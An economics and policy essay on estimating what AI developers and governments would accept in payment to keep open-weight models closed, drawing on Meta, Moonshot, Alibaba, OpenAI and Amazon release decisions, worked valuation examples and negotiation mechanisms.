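A state and a developer can value the same release very differently. Suppose releasing a model would raise the developer's profit by $30 million and bring the rest of the country chip sales, influence and prestige worth $170 million. A government that counts both values the release at $200 million. If a buyer pays the developer $30 million to keep the model closed, the payment replaces the developer's lost profit, but the rest of the country still misses out on $170 million. The government could then pay another developer to publish a similar model, and the buyer would have gained very little.

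If the buyer pays both, it should pay the government $170 million and the developer $30 million. This leaves neither worse off, because the government's $200 million figure already includes the developer's profit. If the buyer pays only the government, which then bans the release, the developer loses $30 million unless the government passes some of the money on. The developer may then lobby against the ban or move its staff abroad.

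A subsidy can make a developer demand payment for keeping its weights closed, even if it would otherwise have done so for free. Suppose release would cost the developer $20 million and the government offers it $35 million to publish. The developer now gains $15 million from release, so it would ask for at least that much to keep the weights closed. If a buyer who wanted them kept closed first persuaded the government to withdraw the subsidy, the developer would need no payment.

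The order of negotiation also depends on who can stop a release. In China the government can, so its agreement might be enough, at least for a while. Liang told investors that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek a cent if the company failed, so he may not expect much compensation if the government orders it to stop. In the United States the Action Plan leaves the choice to developers, and Cheung and Wang point out that the government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A buyer there would have to deal with each developer or wait for a new law.

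DeepSeek and Beijing can also value the same form of payment differently. DeepSeek is short of computing power, so legal access to large numbers of Nvidia's best chips might be worth more to it than cash. Beijing would probably value that access much less, because every Nvidia chip DeepSeek bought could mean fewer sales for Huawei.

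## What decisions to open, delay or close reveal

Every time developers finish a model, they choose whether to make its weights public, a choice governments hardly ever face. Developers know their own costs and plans far better than outsiders do, so their choices are evidence of what release is worth to them, even if they never publish a figure.

### How a choice bounds a value

Suppose a developer expects a gross gain of G from releasing a model, and expects release to cost it L, mostly in lost sales of access. If the developer is free to choose,

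it releases the model: G ≥ L

it keeps the model closed: G ≤ L

If a developer's only alternative to release is staying closed, the minimum payment it would accept to stay closed is G − L, its gain from release minus its loss. Its choice shows only whether G − L is positive or negative. Estimating the amount requires a separate estimate of L, for example from the developer's accounts. If a developer expects to lose $50 million in sales from a release and goes ahead, it must expect to gain at least $50 million.

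Many releases are poor evidence about the size of G because L is small. A developer that publishes a model no better than the free ones already available loses few sales, so we learn only that it expected to gain something. A closed model that earns billions is equally uninformative, because G could be anything up to those billions. The useful cases are models that a developer published although it could have sold them at a good profit, and models that it kept closed although they earned little.

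If a developer opens one model and keeps another closed, the closed model limits only the estimate of what a second release would add, not the estimate of what openness is worth to the developer in total. Suppose a developer expects to gain $300 million by opening its older model, at a cost of $20 million in sales, and only another $10 million by opening its newer one too, at a cost of $200 million. It will open the older model and keep the newer one closed. The second decision shows that the developer expected opening the newer model to add less than $200 million, but openness is still worth at least $300 million to it in total.

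A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later. Keeping it closed therefore shows that the developer preferred waiting to releasing it at that time, so the date of each decision matters.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta published the weights of its leading Llama models until April 2025. On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had said on a podcast a year earlier that a big enough change in capabilities might make release unsafe (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). The letter required no sacrifice from Meta and did not commit it to anything, so Meta's later decisions are better evidence.

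| Date | Model | Its place among Meta's models | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Most capable | Open weights |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Most capable | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Small model for laptops | Open weights |
| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder | Most capable | Closed |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Below Muse Wonder | Open weights, with limits on hosting |

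When Meta launched the closed Muse Spark, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models too, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 and said it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan described as its most advanced model on the market. Meta published those weights three days after launching a better model, Muse Wonder, which it sells through its API (*Muse Wonder*, 2026).

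The August promise is more informative than the October release because Meta could still choose freely between an open and a closed Muse Spark 1.2 when it made the promise. By October, going back on it would have lost Meta goodwill. Even in August, though, Meta probably knew that Muse Wonder was coming.

Meta apparently gave up little by releasing Muse Spark Open. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports Meta's own test results. The model scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, while the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored 85, and GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 also beat it. It came first on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can find and use the right software tools. Customers already had several capable free models to choose from, so Meta could not have charged much more for this one by keeping it closed. We can therefore infer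 from the release only that Meta expected to gain more than a fairly small loss.

The case of Muse Wonder is different because Meta now needs income from AI more than it did in 2024. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that Meta's capital spending was $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $17.01 billion a year earlier, and that its free cash flow had shrunk to $784 million. In 2024 Zuckerberg thought technical leads were too small for release to give much away, but in August 2026 he wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was arguing against rules that would delay American models, but the same reasoning applies to a company that gives its own lead away.

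In October, Meta kept Muse Wonder closed without payment, so a buyer should have had to pay nothing then for an agreement covering only Meta's most capable model. An agreement that also covered models one step behind would have had to compensate Meta for whatever it expected to gain from Muse Spark Open.

### What the Muse licence holds back

The licence for Muse Spark Open limits what Meta loses. Developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. But a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, Riley reports. Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

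The Llama 2 licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which meant Meta's largest rivals. The new threshold affects far smaller companies, but only if they sell access to the model. A bank of any size can run it for its own staff. Meta presumably restricted the uses it expected would lose it money, which suggests that it now worries more about hosting revenue than about helping another social network.

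Early prices fit this. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists five hosts the day after release, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Tunguz, in *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs*, gives the same prices for Muse Spark 1.3 on Meta's own API. Meta's agreements with the hosts may fix the price, or the hosts may have copied it for the launch. If the prices stay equal while other open models get cheaper, the agreements are the more likely explanation. Meta would then have kept much of its control over what large hosts charge, despite publishing the weights.

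Meta also offers a much lower price, $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, to customers who let it train on their data. This discount is a rare market price for the usage records that a developer loses when other companies host its model. It comes to $1.15 per million input tokens, which suggests the records from those tokens are worth up to that much to Meta. If open weights moved a trillion input tokens a year from Meta's discounted service to outside hosts, Meta would lose records worth about $1.15 million. The records may be worth less, because part of the discount probably serves to win customers.

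### Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and Amazon

Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence of a large gain than Meta's October release, because no free model was as good. A month after its weights came out, it led all open-weight models on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). If keeping K3.1 Pro closed would have earned Moonshot an extra $8 million a month for the three months until another developer published an equally good model, Moonshot must have expected to gain at least $24 million from release. The true minimum could be much lower, since a company short of chips can't serve many more customers even as the only seller.

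The delay from October 23 to November 4 gives a second, smaller bound. If being the only seller was worth an extra $200,000 a day, Moonshot expected a 12-day wait to cost it less than $2.4 million in lost attention and goodwill. It apparently also thought that waiting much longer would cost more than it earned. But Chinese developers usually wait 10 to 14 days, so Moonshot may just have followed custom or needed the time to help hosts prepare.

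Alibaba could have released Qwen4-Max with restrictions on commercial use, as it did with the largest Qwen 3.8 model. Such a licence would have protected most of its sales, so L would have been small. Alibaba still kept the model closed, which suggests that it expected to gain very little from a restricted release. This is a tighter bound than a choice between closed weights and a fully permissive licence would give. The bound covers only the launch, because Alibaba can still publish the weights later.

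OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten important open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026, and gpt-oss is the only one not from a Chinese company. OpenAI's closed flagships bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, so its decision not to release them sets only a very loose upper limit on what openness might be worth to it. The small open model is more useful evidence because OpenAI trained it to give it away, so the expected gain had to cover the cost of training as well as any lost sales. If training gpt-oss cost $10 million and the model took $5 million in sales from OpenAI's cheaper products, OpenAI must have expected to gain at least $15 million.

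Amazon's release of Ergo shows the risk of relying on what executives say. Matt Garman had spoken of not giving away a model that cost billions, but Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026, and it became the strongest American open-weight model. Ergo may have cost much less than billions, and Amazon can earn money by renting out the chips that run it. Anyone who had taken Garman's remark as a forecast would have estimated that Amazon would require no payment to keep its weights closed.

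### Openness near the frontier

The best models are mostly closed. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which ranks models by their September 1 scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the top four were closed and the next four were open. This fits Habibi's finding that developers are less likely to publish a model with a large lead. However, Jamison and Yu, who studied only open models, found almost no extra cost of openness near the frontier.

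A ranking can't show that being near the frontier causes developers to close their models. Closed developers may be at the top partly because they are closed, since selling access pays for the chips that train the next model. Comparing models from the same company avoids some of this problem. Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI have kept the weights of their strongest recent models private and released those of weaker ones, and Mistral for a time sold access to its flagship while giving smaller models away.

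Still, distance from the frontier can't be the whole explanation. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured this distance as the number of days from when a closed model with at least the same score first went on sale to when the open model's weights became public.

| Model | Weights published | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
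| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

In 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, although it was the company's best model and only 71 days behind the frontier. In April 2026 it kept Muse Spark closed, although *Life After Llama* puts that model fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's decision changed because it had more to lose. It had no business selling access to models in 2024, but by 2026 it was building one. Moonshot publishes the weights of models just as close to the frontier, perhaps because many of the foreign companies that use them would never have bought access from China.

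On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag depends on when one measures it, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Three months therefore probably underestimates how long a closed leader can sell something that customers can't get for free.

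The lag also depends on the release decisions it might help to explain. Twelve of the 64 days of lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro came from Moonshot waiting to publish the weights of a model it was already selling. When a developer stops publishing its best model, the measured lag can grow even though the developer's ability hasn't changed. A study of whether developers stop releasing weights as they near the frontier should therefore measure how far each developer's best model, open or closed, is from the frontier.

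### Asking the beneficiaries to pay

Meta spent about a year asking others to help pay for training Llama, according to a report by The Information quoted on Gruber's blog (2025). Its most serious talks were with Amazon and Microsoft, and it also approached Databricks, IBM, Oracle and at least one Middle Eastern investor. Talks about this "Llama Consortium" were continuing in early 2025. Meta mainly wanted money, but would also have taken servers. In return, it discussed telling partners more about how it trained the model or promoting their services, for instance by sending an executive to speak at a partner's conference.

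This pitch was a rare chance to see what the companies that profit from an open model would pay for it. Gruber names no company that agreed, and he found the pitch ridiculous. But companies can refuse to pay for something valuable to them if they expect to get it anyway.

Suppose the next Llama would cost Meta $200 million to train and bring five cloud companies $50 million each in profit. Together they would gain $250 million, so they could cover the full training cost and still profit. Meta asks each of them for $40 million. If a company expects Meta to train and publish the model regardless, the only benefit it gets from paying is a conference speaker. It should pay only if its refusal would lower the chance of a release by at least 80 percentage points, and a single company's refusal is unlikely to have that large an effect.

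The companies Meta asked had other reasons to refuse. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and a better Llama would have competed with both. After January 2025 they could also host DeepSeek's R1 without paying DeepSeek. Some may already have been sharing their Llama revenue with Meta. *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025) describes a court filing that disclosed such agreements but didn't name the hosts.

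Conditional pledges would be a better test. Meta could announce that it would train and publish a model only if pledges reached $200 million by a certain date, and would collect nothing otherwise. Each company would know that not pledging might stop the project. Companies would still try to get the others to pay most of the money, so the total pledged would be a minimum estimate of what the model was worth to them. The test would work only if the companies believed that Meta would otherwise keep the model closed, and few people would have believed that in early 2025.

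Like a government subsidy for openness, pledges that depended on release would also raise the payment Meta needed to stay closed.

### Other explanations

A developer may keep a model closed for reasons mostly unrelated to sales. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. If Meta fears a lawsuit or a scandal, or doesn't want to cause harm, release is worth less to it. It still needs no payment to keep the model closed, so the bound holds. But it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference in value to lost sales, because a new safeguard could make Meta want to release the model even if its sales hadn't changed.

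The timing of releases might help separate the two motives. A model held back for safety should be released once safety work is complete, while one held back to protect sales should be released after a better model launches. Muse Spark Open fits both patterns, because Meta gave it extra safety training and tested it against the company's own risk thresholds, then released it three days after Muse Wonder. A few more releases would make the pattern clearer. But the evidence may become harder to interpret, because Zuckerberg has said that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether Meta meets them, according to Axios. The board could then keep a model closed even if Meta's managers wanted to release it.

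Legal pressure can make the inference fail altogether, because a developer that isn't allowed to publish its weights hasn't chosen to keep them closed. Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba about restricting foreign access to the best models, and Beijing proposed new export controls about a month before the company launched Qwen4-Max. The draft rules didn't stop every release, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro under them. But officials may have put more pressure on Alibaba, or Alibaba may have been more cautious, so its decision is weaker evidence of a low minimum payment than it first appears. In Europe, the AI Act slightly favours openness by exempting some open-source models from documentation requirements. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, so it probably does little for frontier models.

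Meta closed its best model after its new Superintelligence Labs took over from the teams that had built Llama. New managers may have changed the policy, but they can't be the whole reason, because Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout and the same laboratory went back to open releases within months. The new laboratory may also have had no one to spare for the documentation, testing and work with hosts that a release requires. Zuckerberg wrote in August that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running".

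Falling behind can push a company toward releasing its weights or toward keeping them closed. A weak model earns little, so giving it away sacrifices little revenue, and Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum. But publishing a weak model can also hurt a developer's reputation, as Llama 4 did. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* instead attributes the return to a sharp rise in the cost of running AI and to companies wanting more control over their models. If that is right, Meta expected to gain more from openness in August than it had in April.

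Finally, a developer can be wrong about what it will gain. Meta presumably expected Llama 4 to do better than it did. A choice reveals what the developer expected at the time, and those expectations also determine what payment it will accept. The bound therefore holds for a buyer negotiating at that time even if the forecast is wrong, but a wrong forecast makes an old decision a poor guide to the next one. Repeated decisions are more reliable, since a developer that keeps publishing after seeing the results of earlier releases probably isn't just repeating a mistake. Alibaba had released hundreds of Qwen models before it closed Qwen4-Max, so it knew a good deal about what openness had brought in. Meta had barely begun to sell access to its models when it closed Muse Spark, so it had less experience of the alternative to openness.

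## Adding the gains into one figure

A release shows that the developer expected to gain something from it, but a buyer has to offer a particular amount. Estimating that amount takes six steps:

1. Fix the alternative: what the agreement forbids, for how long, and what the developer would do instead.
2. Estimate each yearly gain, counting only what the developer would lose by taking that alternative.
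3. Remove anything that appears under two headings.
4. Subtract the sales of access that release costs the developer.
5. Multiply by the time for which the model stays competitive.
6. Report a range, with the assumptions behind each end.

### Two invented firms

An advertising firm runs an AI model for very many users and also sells some access to it. Another firm earns nearly all its income from selling access. Each has a new model, and under the agreement each would keep it closed and sell access. Figures are in millions of dollars a year unless stated otherwise.

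| | Advertising firm | Seller of access |
|---|---|---|
| Lower running costs | 400 | 50 |
| Work by outside developers | 200 | 300 |
| Cheaper hiring | 100 | 100 |
| Lost sales of access | −300 | −2,000 |
| Net gain from release | 400 | −1,550 |

If the models stay competitive for nine months, the advertising firm gains three-quarters of 400, or 300, and would want at least that much to keep its model closed. The seller of access would keep its model closed without payment. Its gross gain of 450 is well over half of the advertising firm's 700, but it would stay closed even if the true gain were four times as large.

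That result depends on what the agreement forbids. If the seller could also release a small model that gained it 60 and cost it 15 in sales, a ban on all open weights would cost it 45 a year.

The gain also depends on the licence the developer chooses. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, companies can use Moonshot's Kimi K3 internally for free, but a company that wants to sell it as a service needs a deal with Moonshot. If a licence like this recovered 120 of the advertising firm's lost sales but put off outside developers whose work was worth 40, the firm's net gain would rise to 480 a year, and it would want 360 for nine months. A stricter licence can therefore make a developer more expensive to pay off, so a buyer should base its estimate on the kind of release the developer would actually choose.

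Multiplying everything by nine months assumes that the gains and losses start and stop together. If another developer published an equally good model after four months, the lost sales would end then, while the gains might last the full nine months. The firm would gain 525 and lose 100, for a net gain of 425. If instead outside work and lower running costs took three months to arrive, the net gain would be 150.

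A multi-year agreement covering every model would cost the firm 400 a year for as long as it kept making competitive models. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, uses a ten-year period for regulations and a discount rate of 3.5% after inflation. On those terms, 400 a year is worth about 3,300 today. A company that discounted future profits at 10% would value it at about 2,500. Few people could forecast the AI model market ten years ahead, so a buyer would probably do better to agree on a yearly price and review it.

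### Gains that appear twice

The advertising firm's 700 is what remains after removing double counting. Its departments might have reported 930:

| Reported gain | Amount | Amount that counts | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower running costs | 400 | 400 | |
| Work by outside developers | 350 | 200 | 150 of it made the models cheaper to run |
| Cheaper hiring | 100 | 100 | |
| Goodwill | 80 | 0 | It consists of easier hiring and more outside work |

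Using the departments' total would raise the nine-month figure from 300 to about 470.

Prospect gives a well-known example from transport. A new railway makes journeys to a place faster, which raises the price of land there, so an appraisal can count only one of the two gains. Adoption of open weights raises the same problem because it contributes to revenue, feedback and prestige. An estimate should therefore not value adoption separately.

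A single adopter can still produce two gains that both count. A company that pays the developer for hosting and also reports a serious fault brings in revenue and saves the developer some engineering work. But the hosting revenue and the "value of the customer relationship" are probably the same money. The safest check is to trace each gain to where it would appear in the developer's accounts.

The same check applies to published estimates. Jamison and Yu define continuation value to include future revenue from services, market share and technological leadership. Adding a separate forecast of later hosting revenue to their figure would count that revenue twice.

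### The range and the break-even point

The Green Book recommends giving a central estimate with the lowest and highest values that are reasonable. For the advertising firm, these might be:

| | Least favourable to release | Central | Most favourable to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower running costs | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Work by outside developers | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| Cheaper hiring | 50 | 100 | 150 |
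| Lost sales of access | −500 | −300 | −150 |
| Net gain per year | −200 | 400 | 1,000 |

A range from −200 to 1,000 is too wide to be much use, and it requires every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. The usual approximation squares each difference from the central estimate, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(200² + 150² + 50² + 200²) ≈ 324

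The differences on the favourable side happen to give the same result, so the range is roughly 75 to 725 a year, or 55 to 545 over nine months.

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because several of the gains depend on adoption. If fewer people use the model than expected, outside developers do less work and the firm attracts fewer recruits. Lost sales may also be smaller, which would partly offset this. A better method is to simulate many possible levels of adoption and calculate all the gains and losses at each one.

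Lost sales matter most in the long run because they can grow quickly. The advertising firm's net gain from release falls to zero when its lost sales reach 700. If release costs it 30% of its sales of access, it loses 300 when those sales are 1,000 and 700 when they are about 2,330. Sales that doubled every year would grow from 1,000 to 2,330 in about 15 months. A buyer that wants the firm to stop releasing weights might not have to pay at all if it could wait that long, and one that signed a ten-year contract today could spend most of the money on something the firm would soon do anyway. Meta may be moving toward this point as it starts to charge for its models.

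### Adding the state

The government of the advertising firm's country would count the firm's gain and then add the effects on everyone else there. Some of these effects have a reasonable price:

| Effect of release | Yearly value to the country |
|---|---|
| The firm's net gain | 400 |
| Lower bills for domestic customers who would have paid the firm | 150 |
| Extra profit for domestic chipmakers and cloud companies | 60 |
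| Protection against losing access to foreign models | 150 |
| Profit on foreign sales that other domestic developers lose | −200 |
| Total | 560 |

Half of the firm's lost sales would have been to domestic customers. The table includes their lower bills because the money they save stays in the country.

Influence, prestige and military advantage are much harder to add to the total. The Green Book describes effects on national security as generally "unmonetisable" and advises officials to count effects they can't price and describe those they can't count. A government could count the countries that run public services on its open models, and the months of technical lead it loses by letting adversaries download them. It could probably only describe prestige. Comparisons with the Olympics or a development bank can suggest how large these values are, but adding such guesses to the 560 would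 make the total look more precise than it is.

It is more useful to ask how large the unpriced effects would have to be to change the decision. If the government accepts 700 a year to prevent release, it values influence and prestige at most 140 more than the lead it would lose by releasing the weights. A refusal would suggest that the difference is greater than 140, although the government might just be holding out for a better offer.

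A buyer could offer some of these benefits directly instead of paying for them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* discusses making access to AI, or a share of the profits from it, conditional on joining safety agreements. It compares this to the American "Atoms for Peace" plan, which promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit the risks. It warns that the countries providing the benefits could break their promises, leaving the recipients more vulnerable than before.

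That is a serious problem when the gain to be replaced is independence. A promise of cheap API access would do little to replace it. A private copy of a good model would do more, but every extra copy makes a leak more likely. Giving a lagging country better technology may also encourage it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

### When other developers stop releasing

All these figures change if other developers stop publishing their weights. In a simple logit market, the kind that Jamison and Yu use, each option's share of users depends on how attractive it is compared with the others. If five open models and one outside option, such as a closed model, are equally attractive, each has a sixth of the users. If four of the open models withdraw, the remaining one has half. If outside work rose in proportion to users, it would be worth 600 to the advertising firm instead of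 200, and the firm's net gain would double to 800.

The logit formula assumes that people who lose their first choice switch to the remaining options in proportion to those options' shares. Here, half would move to the last open model and half to the outside option. But people who chose a model because its weights were open may prefer another open model. Palazzolo reports in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers became more interested in open models after building apps on Anthropic's Fable 5 and then seeing it withdrawn. If everyone who lost an open model moved to the last one, it would have five-sixths of the users.

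The change would also be gradual, because people could keep using the old weights. If each of the four older models were still half as attractive as the new one, the new one would have a quarter of the users. Once each was only a quarter as attractive, the new one would have a third.

The order of negotiation therefore matters. Suppose that each sixth of the market is worth 100 a year to the developer that holds it, and that a buyer signs up the five developers one at a time. The first gives up a sixth of the market and asks for 100. With one developer gone, the second would have a fifth and asks for 120, and the last three ask for 150, 200 and 300. The total is 870, and every developer has a reason to wait until the others have signed. If the agreement takes effect only when all five have signed, a developer that refuses keeps only its sixth of the market. Each should then accept 100, for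 a total of 500.

The last releaser may also gain more from making rivals' products cheaper, because its model may now be the main thing keeping their prices down. It may gain more prestige too, since prestige depends on rank.

Habibi's model suggests an offset. In the model, everyone who uses a free model already uses the best one, so release becomes no more valuable to its developer when weaker free models fall further behind or disappear. Staying closed does become more valuable, because customers have worse alternatives and the developer can charge them more, and the payment that the developer needs falls.

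Both effects could apply to the advertising firm. As the last releaser, it might gain 600 from outside work, 500 from lower running costs, 100 from hiring and 100 from cheaper access to rivals' models, for a gross gain of 1,300. If a closed model could now earn enough that release would cost the firm 900 in sales, the net gain would still be 400. An estimate that included the larger gains but not the lost sales would be far too high.

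Climate policy has a similar problem. Harstad (2012) notes in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* that when a group of countries cuts its emissions, world prices change and countries outside the group typically emit more. He proposes that the group buy the rights to fossil-fuel deposits and leave them unused. Kellogg Insight's *Buy Coal* explains that the group would start with the deposits that cost the most to exploit, which should also be the cheapest to buy.

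Someone paying AI developers not to release weights could likewise start with those that have little to gain from release. But a country that sells the rights to a coal deposit can't create another one in the same place, whereas anyone with enough chips and skilled people can train another model. New releasers have replaced old ones before. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that the share of downloads going to models from Google, Meta and OpenAI fell sharply as unaffiliated developers, community groups and Chinese companies gained share. Many of the smaller groups only repackage other developers' weights, so they couldn't replace a frontier developer. A company with government support might.

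### Published estimates

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a developer or a state would accept in return for not releasing a model, or reported asking one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models are limited, and infers the models' possible value from research on open science and open-source software. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much growth would be lost if frontier training stopped but people could keep improving the software around existing models. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of this question, which concerns training rather than release.

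*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) comes closest to adding the gains into one figure. It compares the total value to society of four policies, ranging from controlled access to releasing the weights with minimal restrictions. Its main idea is that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something equivalent elsewhere. In the baseline, well-funded attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. By the paper's formula, 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute within a year, so immediate release would give new capability to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

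This doesn't show that release is better. Release also helps casual criminals, who have few other sources, and nobody can reverse it. Each of the four policies is best under some assumptions, and the results depend strongly on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Commey treats those inputs as illustrative and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers take to find a substitute.

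With better measurements, a buyer could work out the most it should pay, which differs from the least a developer would accept. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* also considers how much a payer should spend. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. That could justify spending 5% of GDP every year to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. In the United States, this would be well over a trillion dollars a year, thousands of times what the advertising firm would want. A buyer's main difficulty may therefore be showing that one developer's restraint would reduce the risk, since other developers could release similar models.

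*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) studies how penalties and openness thresholds affect a developer's choice. A guaranteed penalty of 300 for releasing would influence the advertising firm's decision as much as a payment of 300 for not releasing. But the penalty would leave the firm 300 worse off than it is today, so the firm would lobby against it.

### What only the developer knows

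Outsiders can see a developer's prices, licences and download counts, but they usually can't see what it costs the developer to run its models, how many customers came because of the free weights, or how soon it expects to replace the open model with a better one.

They also can't see how much of the possible harm the developer takes into account. In Commey's model, a private laboratory subtracts from its profit the share of the harm it expects to bear itself. Suppose the advertising firm thinks that releasing its model would cause $2 billion of harm to others. If lawsuits, bad publicity and its own conscience make it count 5% of that, the payment it needs falls from $300 million to $200 million. If it counts 15%, it needs no payment. Stricter liability could therefore reduce the cost of an agreement, even if no court ordered the firm to pay.

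Share prices are unlikely to fill the gap. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* examined market movements around 23 open and 24 closed releases. It found hints that shares in American AI-linked technology companies did worse around open releases, but the results were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. A gain of $300 million is only 0.02% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company, whose shares can easily move 1% on an ordinary day.

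The developer could supply the missing numbers, but it has a reason to inflate them once it knows someone may pay it to withhold the model. It could exaggerate its gains, hide its best alternative or threaten a release it never intended. It might even train a model just to collect the payment.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that developers of closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. These rivals know the business well enough to estimate what release is worth, but they might understate it to make restrictions look cheap. They could also afford to help pay a developer to withhold its weights, though paying a competitor not to launch a product would probably break competition law.

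Budgets and forecasts that the developer wrote before anyone mentioned payment are better evidence. A buyer could compare the forecasts for earlier releases with what happened, as the Green Book recommends for public projects. If past releases produced only 60% of the expected gains, the advertising firm's 700 would become 420, and its nine-month figure would fall from 300 to 90. But if its managers still sincerely believed in the 700, they would refuse 90, and the buyer would have to convince them that their forecast was too high or pay more than 90.

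A buyer could also make exaggeration costly. The developer writes down the least it would accept to keep the model closed, and the buyer then draws a price at random. If the price is at least that high, the developer receives it and keeps the model closed. Otherwise there is no deal. The developer's figure affects only whether there is a deal, so a firm whose true minimum is 300 gains nothing by writing 500, and it would miss a profit of 100 if the price were 400. If it wrote 200, it might have to accept 250, which is less than its minimum.

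This method works well in experiments with small sums, but it would be hard to use for a frontier model. The buyer has to be willing to let the release go ahead if the price is below the developer's minimum, and a developer that doubts this will still ask for too much. Competition in an auction among several developers could limit exaggeration, but each developer's minimum would depend on which of the others won. Trials with less capable models would be safer and could at least show how far developers' stated figures exceed what they accept.

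### Aims that money may not replace

Some of what a developer wants from release may have no price. Liang Wenfeng has described open source as part of DeepSeek's culture, and Mark Zuckerberg has argued that a few institutions shouldn't control the most capable AI. These views belong in an estimate because both men control their companies enough to act on them.

An aim can still have a cash equivalent if its holder would trade it for something else. If Liang turned down an offer 200 above DeepSeek's financial gain from release, openness would be worth at least another 200 to him. Zuckerberg kept Muse Wonder closed without being paid to, which suggests that his support for openness has limits. People can also use statements of principle to negotiate a better price.

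But there may be no sum that Liang would accept. He might feel that taking money to stop publishing would betray the researchers who joined DeepSeek for its openness, and a larger offer could make that feeling worse. In that case the analyst should report the financial part and state that no known payment would be enough. A very large number would wrongly suggest that a rich enough buyer could persuade him.

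Developers who would refuse money might accept other terms. Zuckerberg might accept a limit on open weights if it also bound closed developers and guaranteed cheap access to their models, since he says he worries that a few institutions will control the technology. Liang might accept a limit that let DeepSeek keep publishing its methods and smaller models. A buyer could test this by offering each of them several packages with different mixes of money, access and publishing rights, and seeing which ones they would seriously discuss.
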